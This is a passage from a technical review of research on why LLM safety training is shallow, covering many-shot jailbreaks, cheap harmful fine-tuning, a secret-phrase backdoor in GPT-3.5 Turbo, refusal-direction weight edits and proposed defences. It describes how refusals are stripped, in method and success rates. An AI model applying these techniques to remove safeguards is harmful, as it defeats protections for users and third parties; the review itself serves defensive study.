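The theorem assumes that a permanently bad component keeps a fixed share of the model, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Suppose a model has at least a 50% chance of refusing each harmful request, however many harmful answers come before it. The probability that it gives *n* harmful answers in a row is then at most 0.5 to the power *n*, which eventually falls below any fixed share *w*. The model therefore has no component that always complies, even though it gives every individual harmful answer some probability. The theorem doesn't rule out safety training that lets a model recover after a prompt of any length, because it covers only models without that ability.

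The theorem also doesn't involve a base model. The KL penalty gives one reason to expect harmful behaviour to survive, because the ideal penalised solution makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. But a model far from its base could also contain a persistent bad component, and the theorem would apply equally to that model.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract a real component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and used its text as the prompt. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. They estimated that *b* was about five times smaller for the pretrained model. They therefore conjecture that safety training may have made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. If so, moving a model away from its base partly helps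 the attacker.

Real models may not follow Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian curve, a power law and two other curves to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four curves fitted about equally well, so we cannot tell from the curve's shape how the models learn. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

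Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which is more relevant to drift. In the fitted Bayesian curves, instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the probability of that behaviour still rose to near its maximum in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changed how likely each behaviour was before any examples, but not what the model had learned about each one.

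Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. A little fine-tuning mainly shifted the models' default predictions toward that source. More fine-tuning also made the models worse at learning the other four from examples in the prompt, and larger models needed more of it before this happened. They suggest that instruction tuning of real models may be too brief, compared with pretraining, to have this effect. The results support the view that small changes leave behaviour within reach, since more fine-tuning presumably means more drift, but Arora and colleagues did not measure drift.

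### Harmful examples or sheer length?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmless examples often help an attacker, which suggests that many-shot attacks don't work only by teaching a pattern. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and ending each with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones or better. Even meaningless filler text was effective.

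Total prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. The success rate typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as a power law would suggest.

Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments began with a role-play instruction that encouraged the model to comply. With a neutral instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The filler may therefore further weaken refusals that the role-play instruction has already weakened. Anil and colleagues' standard prompts contained no such instruction, so the two studies may have measured partly different weaknesses.

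Kim and colleagues also tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Harmful examples raised the attack success rate, but harmless ones did not. The instruction-tuned version was less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. In this pair, at least, the weakness to harmless examples appeared during post-training, so it cannot be left over from the base model.

The way a prompt presents its examples also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a related effect, in which harmful answers on a narrow subject lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Misbehaviour rose when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect varied between models. Length alone cannot explain why the presentation matters, so long prompts probably help an attacker both by weakening refusals generally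 and by supplying a pattern to follow.

### The mechanism that the examples activate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. After one example, the activations lay among those for harmful requests. They moved steadily with more examples, and by 16 they lay among those for harmless requests.

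Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that the prompt acts like a temporary fine-tuning attack. Their measurements are compatible with that, but their derivation doesn't prove it. The derivation assumes that the activations under attack are those the model would have after a small training step on the examples, and works out the consequences without showing that the model computes such a step.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, and set them to zero. They found these weights using ordinary harmful requests and answers, with no many-shot prompts. They then attacked the models with 256 examples and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.

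| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.286 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.240 | 0.013 |

The examples therefore seem to activate a mechanism the model already has rather than build the ability to answer harmfully from nothing. The evidence is much stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama, which kept more than half of its score. The edited models also refused more readily in general, which probably accounts for some of the fall in scores.

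An existing mechanism may have changed since the base model was trained. Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful answers with little loss of ability, but mainly in aligned models. In OLMo 3 7B, harmful answers became separable from other abilities gradually over post-training. Post-training apparently reorganised the mechanism that produces harmful answers, but attackers could still use it.

### Later defences

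*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenged the finding that training cannot slow in-context learning of harmful behaviour. Panickssery had also worked on the study that reported this finding. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations, a harmless pattern-learning task, and many-shot attacks followed by safe answers.

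Extra examples no longer made harmful or insulting answers more probable on three of the four test sets. On the fourth they still did, but more slowly. When prompts filled most of the experiment's 8,192-token window, typically with 48 examples, the trained model almost never gave an inappropriate answer. It kept its conversational ability, could still learn a harmless task from examples, and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

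Training data may explain the difference from the earlier result. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 65. Their tests stayed within the lengths the model had trained on, so they do not show that it would resist much longer prompts. On the fourth test set, they estimate that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, and many current models accept longer prompts than that.

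A company that hosts a model can also alter prompts before they reach it, for example by removing the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, so that an attacker has to imitate them with ordinary text. Ackerman and Panickssery found that this alone stopped the attack on three of the four test sets. Anil and colleagues added text to a prompt with 205 harmful examples. Examples of refusals at the start cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%.

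Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of a safety example depends heavily on its position in the prompt. They added a single refused request to many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the attacker's request. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Like the reinserted assistant marker in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the late refusal restores safe behaviour without changing the weights. It doesn't protect against attackers who run the model themselves, because they can leave it out.

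### Newer models

More recent large models appear harder to break with examples alone. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested models without any defence, attacks with 256 examples succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. The success rate reached 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and peaked at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 examples. The paper also lists the Qwen and Llama figures under a 32-example setting, so exactly how the rates vary with prompt length is uncertain. But the rates for the larger models still rose as the prompts grew.

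Evidence on models released in 2026 is limited. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), attacks that used a few examples worked on GPT-5.4 at least once for three of five harmful requests, though only 1.7% of attempts succeeded. They never worked on six other models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Five requests are too few to rank models, and results from short prompts are weak evidence of how hundreds of examples would affect them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with inserted harmful turns, but the published score does not show how susceptibility changes with the number of turns.

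### Closeness or in-context learning

The evidence points more directly to in-context learning than to closeness to the base model as the reason long prompts can bring harmful behaviour back. Models learn harmful and harmless patterns along similar curves, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not depend on drift. Closeness probably contributes indirectly, because developers want post-training to preserve in-context learning, and a model that keeps this ability can also learn from harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that the two kinds of learning can be separated, at least for moderately long prompts, since their model stopped following most harmful patterns but still learned a harmless one.

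Comparing an attacked model with its base model would not be enough to show that the attack has restored the base model's behaviour. If both receive the same 256 harmful examples, their answers may instead become similar because both have learned the same pattern from the prompt.

A better experiment would train several copies of one base model to drift from it by different amounts on long harmful dialogues. The copies would need to learn harmless tasks equally fast from examples in the prompt. Researchers would then estimate *C*, α and *K* for harmful answers in each copy. If closeness to the base model makes the attack work, α should fall or *K* should rise as drift increases. If in-context learning alone is enough, α for harmful answers should stay close to its value for harmless tasks, whatever the drift.

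The researchers could also use a behaviour that pretraining cannot have supplied, such as writing in an invented notation. They would teach the notation to one copy of the base model, then train that copy and an untaught one to refuse to use it. If examples in the prompt overcame the refusal equally fast in both copies, the attack would not depend on behaviour left over from earlier training. If the examples worked much faster in the copy that had learned the notation, the attack would also depend on stored behaviour.

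## How cheaply does further training undo safety?

A many-shot prompt works only while it is in the context window, but a fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights, so the refusals are gone for every later request. It is well established that such an attack takes little training. Some researchers infer from this that the model must be falling back to its pretrained behaviour, but that is much less well established.

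### Ten examples and five steps

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial API and Llama-2-7B-Chat directly. The training data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers then tested both models on 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers |
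|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama-2 took five gradient steps (updates of the weights). Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 instructions in 11 categories, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed, and the training changed how readily they used it.

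A second set of ten examples contained no harmful material but trained the models to put obedience first. With the same prompt at test time, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also checked this data with moderation tools, none of which flagged it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues, who had argued that safety training is shallow, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The share rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

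They also looked at where in the answer the changes occurred. The aligned model assigned much lower probability to the first few tokens of the training answers than to the rest, so the gradients were largest there. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model also diverged most from the aligned model at those tokens, as measured on the fine-tuned model's own answers. The aligned model already predicted much of how a harmful answer would continue, so it mainly had to learn to start one.

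This is better evidence for shallow safety than the speed of the attack alone. But the measurement compares the fine-tuned model only with the aligned model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the model back toward the base model.

### Fine-tuning with no attacker

Ordinary customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. After Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained models for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

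Qi, Panda and colleagues trained models on three narrower tasks. Before this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT to 1.8%. The middle column of results shows Llama-2 again, but with the learning rate raised gradually over the first ten steps, a common precaution called warm-up.

| Harmless training task | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with warm-up | Gemma |
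|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Warm-up removed nearly all of the damage without reducing task performance. Most of the harm therefore came from oversized early updates rather than from what the tasks taught. The timing of harm in a separate set of runs is consistent with this. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1% within ten steps, and the rate was only 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

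Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why this happens. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open ordinary answers with a stock phrase about being happy to help, while the training answers went straight to the point. Removing that phrase requires large changes at the first tokens, which also determine whether the model refuses. The success of warm-up is consistent with this hypothesis.

Gemma may have stayed stable because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's, rather than because Google had made it safe in a different way. *Benign Samples Matter!*, a 2025 study, also suggests that the learning rate matters. It selected the harmless examples most likely to damage safety and found that the harm rose to a plateau once the learning rate passed 0.00005. It recommends a lower rate as a simple remedy.

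### Holding the first five tokens in place

If a fine-tuning attack works mainly by changing the first few tokens, keeping those tokens close to the aligned model should stop it. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this with a modified training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln\sigma\Big(\beta_t\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)\Big]$$

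Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position *t*. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. Let ρ be the ratio between a token's probability under the model in training and its probability under the aligned model. The gradient at that token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho^{\beta_t}}.$$

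At the start ρ is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, the multiplier shrinks. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become ten times more probable, the multiplier is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the second to fifth and 0.89 after that, so the model can keep learning later tokens long after it has nearly stopped learning new openings.

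With this objective and warm-up, the attack with 100 harmful examples succeeded 4.6% of the time on Llama-2, down from 88.9%, and 1.9% on Gemma, down from 81.6%. The loss of performance on harmless tasks was mostly small. The largest loss was in school mathematics on Llama-2, where accuracy after training on that task was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Further runs on Llama-2 separate the parts of the method.

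| Fine-tuning method | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 89.4% | 41.6% |
| Weak constraint on every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong constraint on every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on first five tokens, no warm-up | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| Strong on first five tokens, with warm-up | 4.6% | 37.4% |

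Warm-up prevents most accidental harm but does nothing against the 100 harmful examples. It was only a partial defence against training the model to put obedience first, reducing that attack's success rate from 79.5% to 44.8%. Strongly limiting drift at every position keeps the model safe by preventing it from learning much. The useful version limits drift only at the positions where refusal is decided.

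Here the reference model is the aligned one, so staying close to it is a safeguard rather than the warning sign it was in the argument about shallow safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) formalises this. If the aligned model meets its developer's safety goals exactly, the safety lost in fine-tuning equals the KL divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over safety-related prompts rather than the fine-tuning data. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same idea by penalising divergence from the aligned model on a set of safety examples.

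The starting model is assumed to be perfectly aligned, but if its refusals are shallow, the constraint keeps them shallow and would not stop a prefilling attack.

Deeper safety training does not solve the problem by itself either. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to refusal after a harmful opening. Harmless fine-tuning barely affected this model, with a harmful answer rate of 3.8% or less for all three tasks. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%.

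### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

When a company fine-tunes models for its customers, the customers supply only the data. The company runs the training, so it can choose the objective and learning rate, screen the examples and test the result.

Even simple measures help. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. *GradShield* (2026) filters the training data and, in one test against disguised harmful examples, cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7% without reducing performance on the customer's task. For models that write code, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds the aligned model's preference for refusing into the fine-tuning objective.

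Testing the finished model is a weaker defence, because an attacker can train the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and it gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of requests with it. On Llama-2, the constrained objective cut the success rate of a similar attack from 90.9% to 10.9%, so it limits this kind of damage without anyone having to detect it.

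A developer that releases a model's weights can't rely on any of this, because an attacker who has the weights writes the training code and will leave the constraint out. Any protection must already be in the weights when they are released.

### Tamper resistance in open-weight models

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make released weights resist this kind of training. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest independent check so far, *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and searched 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. A judge scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They kept the most harmful result that lowered a general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth, since an attacker has little use for a model that has lost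 its abilities.

For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size offered no protection in two further tests, where training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, but by less. Those results come from a search for the most damaging settings, so they show how bad an accident could be, not how bad it usually is.

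The defences mostly failed. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, did best among the published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's general-knowledge accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help when a few harmful examples slip into an honest customer's data, but not against someone trying to remove the refusals.

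According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), even the papers that propose newer defences show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat those defences. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) reports that full harmful fine-tuning eventually breaks any small open-weight model, so it measures how many steps that takes. How reliably a model refuses is a poor guide to this number. In one test on a Qwen model, the ordinary version needed 18.3 steps on average to reach 80% compliance, while a version built to look safe but break more easily needed 13.3, even though it had complied less often before the attack.

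Resistance to fine-tuning may also matter little if an attacker has an easier route. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, took models hardened with TAR or with SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general abilities. Without any fine-tuning, they edited the weights to remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which makes the attack look stronger, but ten well-chosen versions still reached 70% with SEAM and 15% with TAR.

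So the hardened models still had the harmful knowledge, unlike models pretrained on filtered data. The defences had only made one way of reaching it harder.

### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason why ten examples can undo safety training that used thousands or more. They argue that language models are elastic, so an aligned model tends to return towards the distribution it learned in pretraining when further training disturbs it.

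Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. A model of limited size has to compress an enormous pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. Adding a third, still smaller dataset makes it slightly worse at compressing both. They derive that compression of each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, compression of the alignment text worsens on the order of 10,000 times faster.

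They compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less:

$$F \propto |D_i|\,\cdot\,\Delta\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i}\big).$$

The size of dataset *D_i* corresponds to the stiffness, and the change in the model's divergence from that dataset corresponds to the stretch. This analogy predicts that a model is easier to push back towards pretraining than away from it (resistance), and that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it loses its alignment (rebound).

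To test resistance, they saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning each of three Llama base models on three datasets. They then trained later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones. Training loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier ones' answers in all 27 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.0002. But the two directions used different answers, and one set may just have been easier to predict.

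To test for rebound, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training and they ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as the theory predicts.

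These results measure how safe or positive the output was, not how close the model came to its base model. Unsafe training data makes a model less safe whether the model is returning to its base behaviour or learning new behaviour.

The theorem also differs from real training because it treats the three datasets as one pool that the model learns all at once. Developers train on them in order, and recent data can overwrite what came before. Pooling alone does not favour the larger dataset. If the datasets have no text in common, adding a third shrinks the shares of the other two by the same factor, so a text from either needs the same number of extra bits. The advantage of pretraining must therefore come from the theorem's other assumptions. One is that probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption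 as their main theoretical limitation.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without giving pretraining any special role. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

$$-P_{+}\sum_i q_{+}(i)^2 \;+\; P_{-}\sum_i q_{-}(i)^2,$$

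where *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities that the model's answer will be aligned or misaligned, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the next-token distributions in the two cases. Each sum is large when the model nearly always chooses the same token. A negative total pushes the model towards misalignment.

Suppose both sums are 0.5. The force is then −0.4 on a model that behaves well 90% of the time and +0.4 on one that behaves badly 90% of the time, so it pushes a model away from whichever extreme the model has reached. The force is stronger when behaviour is narrow and repetitive, which would make stock refusals especially easy to reverse.

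Huang and colleagues also found that a model that had lost its alignment regained it faster than it had first acquired it. This held for safety, sentiment and broader misbehaviour. The first round of alignment must have left a trace that fine-tuning did not erase, so a model that has stopped refusing still differs from its base model.

### A return or a new behaviour

The rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning teaches a model a new behaviour, answering harmful requests as an assistant, just as it answers any others. Two comparisons would help decide between this and a return to pretrained behaviour. The first measures how far the fine-tuned model diverges from its base model and from its aligned model, on both harmful and ordinary prompts. A return would bring it closer to the base model on both kinds of prompt. The second fine-tunes the base model on the same harmful examples. If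 the attack only restores pretrained behaviour, the two fine-tuned models should end up much the same.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, made a version of the first comparison. Other researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Giordani compared the base, instruction-tuned and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base and insecure-code versions assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned version assigned it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the insecure-code training eroded alignment and let older behaviour re-emerge.

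The main figures rest on single examples, although Giordani reports the same pattern across datasets. Another comparison in the study fits less well with a simple return to the base model. Training on identical code does not cause the broader misbehaviour when the user's request gives a legitimate educational purpose, and Giordani found that training with and without that purpose often moves the weights in different or even opposite directions. If any change to the weights were enough to bring back the base model's behaviour, the stated purpose should matter little.

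*SafeCOMM* (2025) measured divergence from the base model after fine-tuning on telecommunications data. On harmful prompts, divergence was high over the first few tokens and then fell quickly. *SafeCOMM* interprets this as convergence on the unsafe base model, but ordinary aligned models show the same curve, and a full return to the base model would also have removed the early peak.

Orgad and colleagues provide better evidence that harmless fine-tuning uncovers a mechanism already in the model. They had located a small set of weights behind harmful answers, and they fine-tuned models on Dolly, another public set of everyday instructions, with and without those weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 0.300 for harmfulness, but only 0.036 if they had removed the weights first. The difference was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 0.224 with the weights and 0.153 without them.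 As with many-shot attacks, though, the mechanism may have formed after pretraining.

Some attacks may make a model more skilled at harmful tasks as well as more willing to do them. In *Token Buncher* (2025), models trained with harmful reinforcement learning completed complex harmful tasks correctly more often than models trained only to imitate harmful answers. The reinforcement-learned models also kept more of their general ability, so they may have done better because training damaged them less, rather than because they gained new knowledge.

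*TamperBench* comes closest to the second comparison, because Hossain and colleagues attacked base and post-trained versions of the same models. Across the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and its base model 0.84, partly because the post-trained model still refused more often. The order was reversed for the Llama 3 models, whose post-trained versions refused about as often as the base versions after the attack but gave better answers to harmful requests. The differences were mostly modest, but they suggest that an attacker who removes a Llama model's refusals keeps some of the assistant's skill rather than just recovering the base model.

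## Can safety be made deeper without losing ability?

Keeping a model close to its base conflicts with making its safety deeper only if learning to recover from a harmful opening makes the model less capable. Since 2024, several groups have trained small models to recover, and general ability has usually survived when the training also preserved the model's harmless answers. Needless refusals have been a larger but less consistent problem.

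### Safety recovery examples

Ordinary safety data pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues use "safety recovery examples", which insert the start of a harmful answer between the two. The model learns to follow that harmful start with a refusal, often mid-sentence.

The usual sources of training data contain almost no text like this. People who write demonstrations have no reason to start helping with a crime and then break off. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and a model that refuses from the first word almost never writes a harmful opening from which it could recover. Qi and colleagues therefore built the examples artificially, and trained on them with this objective:

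$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

In the first term, *x* is a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer, *r* a refusal and *k* the number of harmful tokens before the refusal. Half the time *k* is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, the anchor, *x′* is an everyday instruction and *y′* is the original model's answer. This term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as before. With α at 0.2, the anchor has four times the weight of the safety term.

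The anchor works much like a drift penalty that applies only to harmless prompts. If the anchor answers are ordinary samples from the original model, the second term equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. The forgetting law uses the KL divergence in the same direction, but measured on the task being learned.

Qi and colleagues could not repeat Meta's safety training, which is not public, so they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further, using 256 harmful requests. This training sharply increased the model's divergence from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates on their 330 test instructions.

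| Attack | Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On general instructions, a judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% after recovery training. The protection was weakest against suffixes, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed many of the model's refusals.

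Extra safety training alone does not explain the improvement. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues described earlier, after 100 harmful tokens, the copy trained on ordinary refusals failed to refuse 84.3% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the copy trained on refusals after harmful openings. The second copy had trained on 50-token openings, and its protection weakened as the supplied text grew longer.

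### A training signal at every position

Recovery examples work around the problem that ordinary safety training gives almost no signal after a harmful opening. Young tackles it in the objective itself, by adding a recovery penalty to the usual terms for harm and drift:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(R\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Q* is a distribution of texts that an attacker might supply. *R* is a set of tokens that could begin a return to refusal, such as "Sorry", and π_θ(*R*|*y*_<t) is the probability that the next token is one of them. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces its weight at later positions.

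Because the openings come from *Q*, not the model, the signal does not vanish as the model learns to refuse. The choice of next token also affects the penalty at every position, including those where it can no longer affect the harm score.

Young works out the ideal solution for those later positions. The penalty adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds that the model begins to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model has a 0.1% chance of beginning to recover at each token of a harmful answer. Adding 5 to the log-odds raises the chance to 13% and gives a divergence from the base model of 0.5 nats at that position. Adding 10 raises the chance to 96% and the divergence to 6.4 nats.

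A model only has to recover once, so the weaker setting may be enough. If the chance of recovery is 13% at each token, the model has a 96% chance of recovering within 23 tokens, and the expected divergence along the way totals about 3.8 nats. Slower recovery therefore needs less drift, but the model may write another sentence of harmful text before it recovers.

The discount makes recovery much less likely later in an answer. If μ is 10 and γ is 0.98, the chance of recovery is 96% at the first token and 0.4% at the hundredth. Young proves that, with no discount, a large enough μ keeps the chance of recovery at or above a chosen level after any opening, however long. But the required μ grows as recovery becomes less likely under the base model, and the total divergence grows with the length of the answer.

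This result is theoretical, and a model could reduce the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then continuing with the harmful answer. Recovery examples partly avoid this loophole because they train the whole refusal. Otherwise, they resemble Young's penalty with equal weight on the first 100 tokens and none after that.

### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

Recovery examples place harmful text only at the start of an answer, but Lyu and colleagues wanted a model to recover wherever it appears. They took a refusal and made 32 versions of it, each cut off at a random point and followed by 50 harmful tokens. They then picked the version in which the current model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text over restarting a refusal, and trained the model to refuse from there.

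Compared with training on harmful openings, this method reduced the failure rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.3% to 5.9% when 100 harmful tokens appeared partway through a refusal. It gave no extra protection against prefilling, where the failure rates were 21.2% and 20.9%. With 100 prefilled tokens, it failed less often than training on openings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (23.1% against 29.0%) but more often on Gemma-2-9B (29.2% against 22.6%). Each method mainly protected against the kind of text used in its training.

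In these tests, an attack counted as a failure if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that wrote such a phrase and then resumed the harmful answer would have counted as safe. Separate tests with a standard harm classifier are more reassuring. In those tests, the success rate of optimised suffixes on Llama-2 fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

### Depth from ordinary preference data

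A model can also become more resistant to prefilling without seeing any recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the ordinary direct preference optimisation loss and changed the order of the training pairs. Before this training, they had the model answer each request and compared its answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the pair. A pair was easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one. Training ran from easy to hard in three stages, and harder pairs were added gradually within each stage.

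After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference for the next. This reset the drift penalty to zero twice, making it easier for the final model to move away from its starting point than it would have been with a fixed reference.

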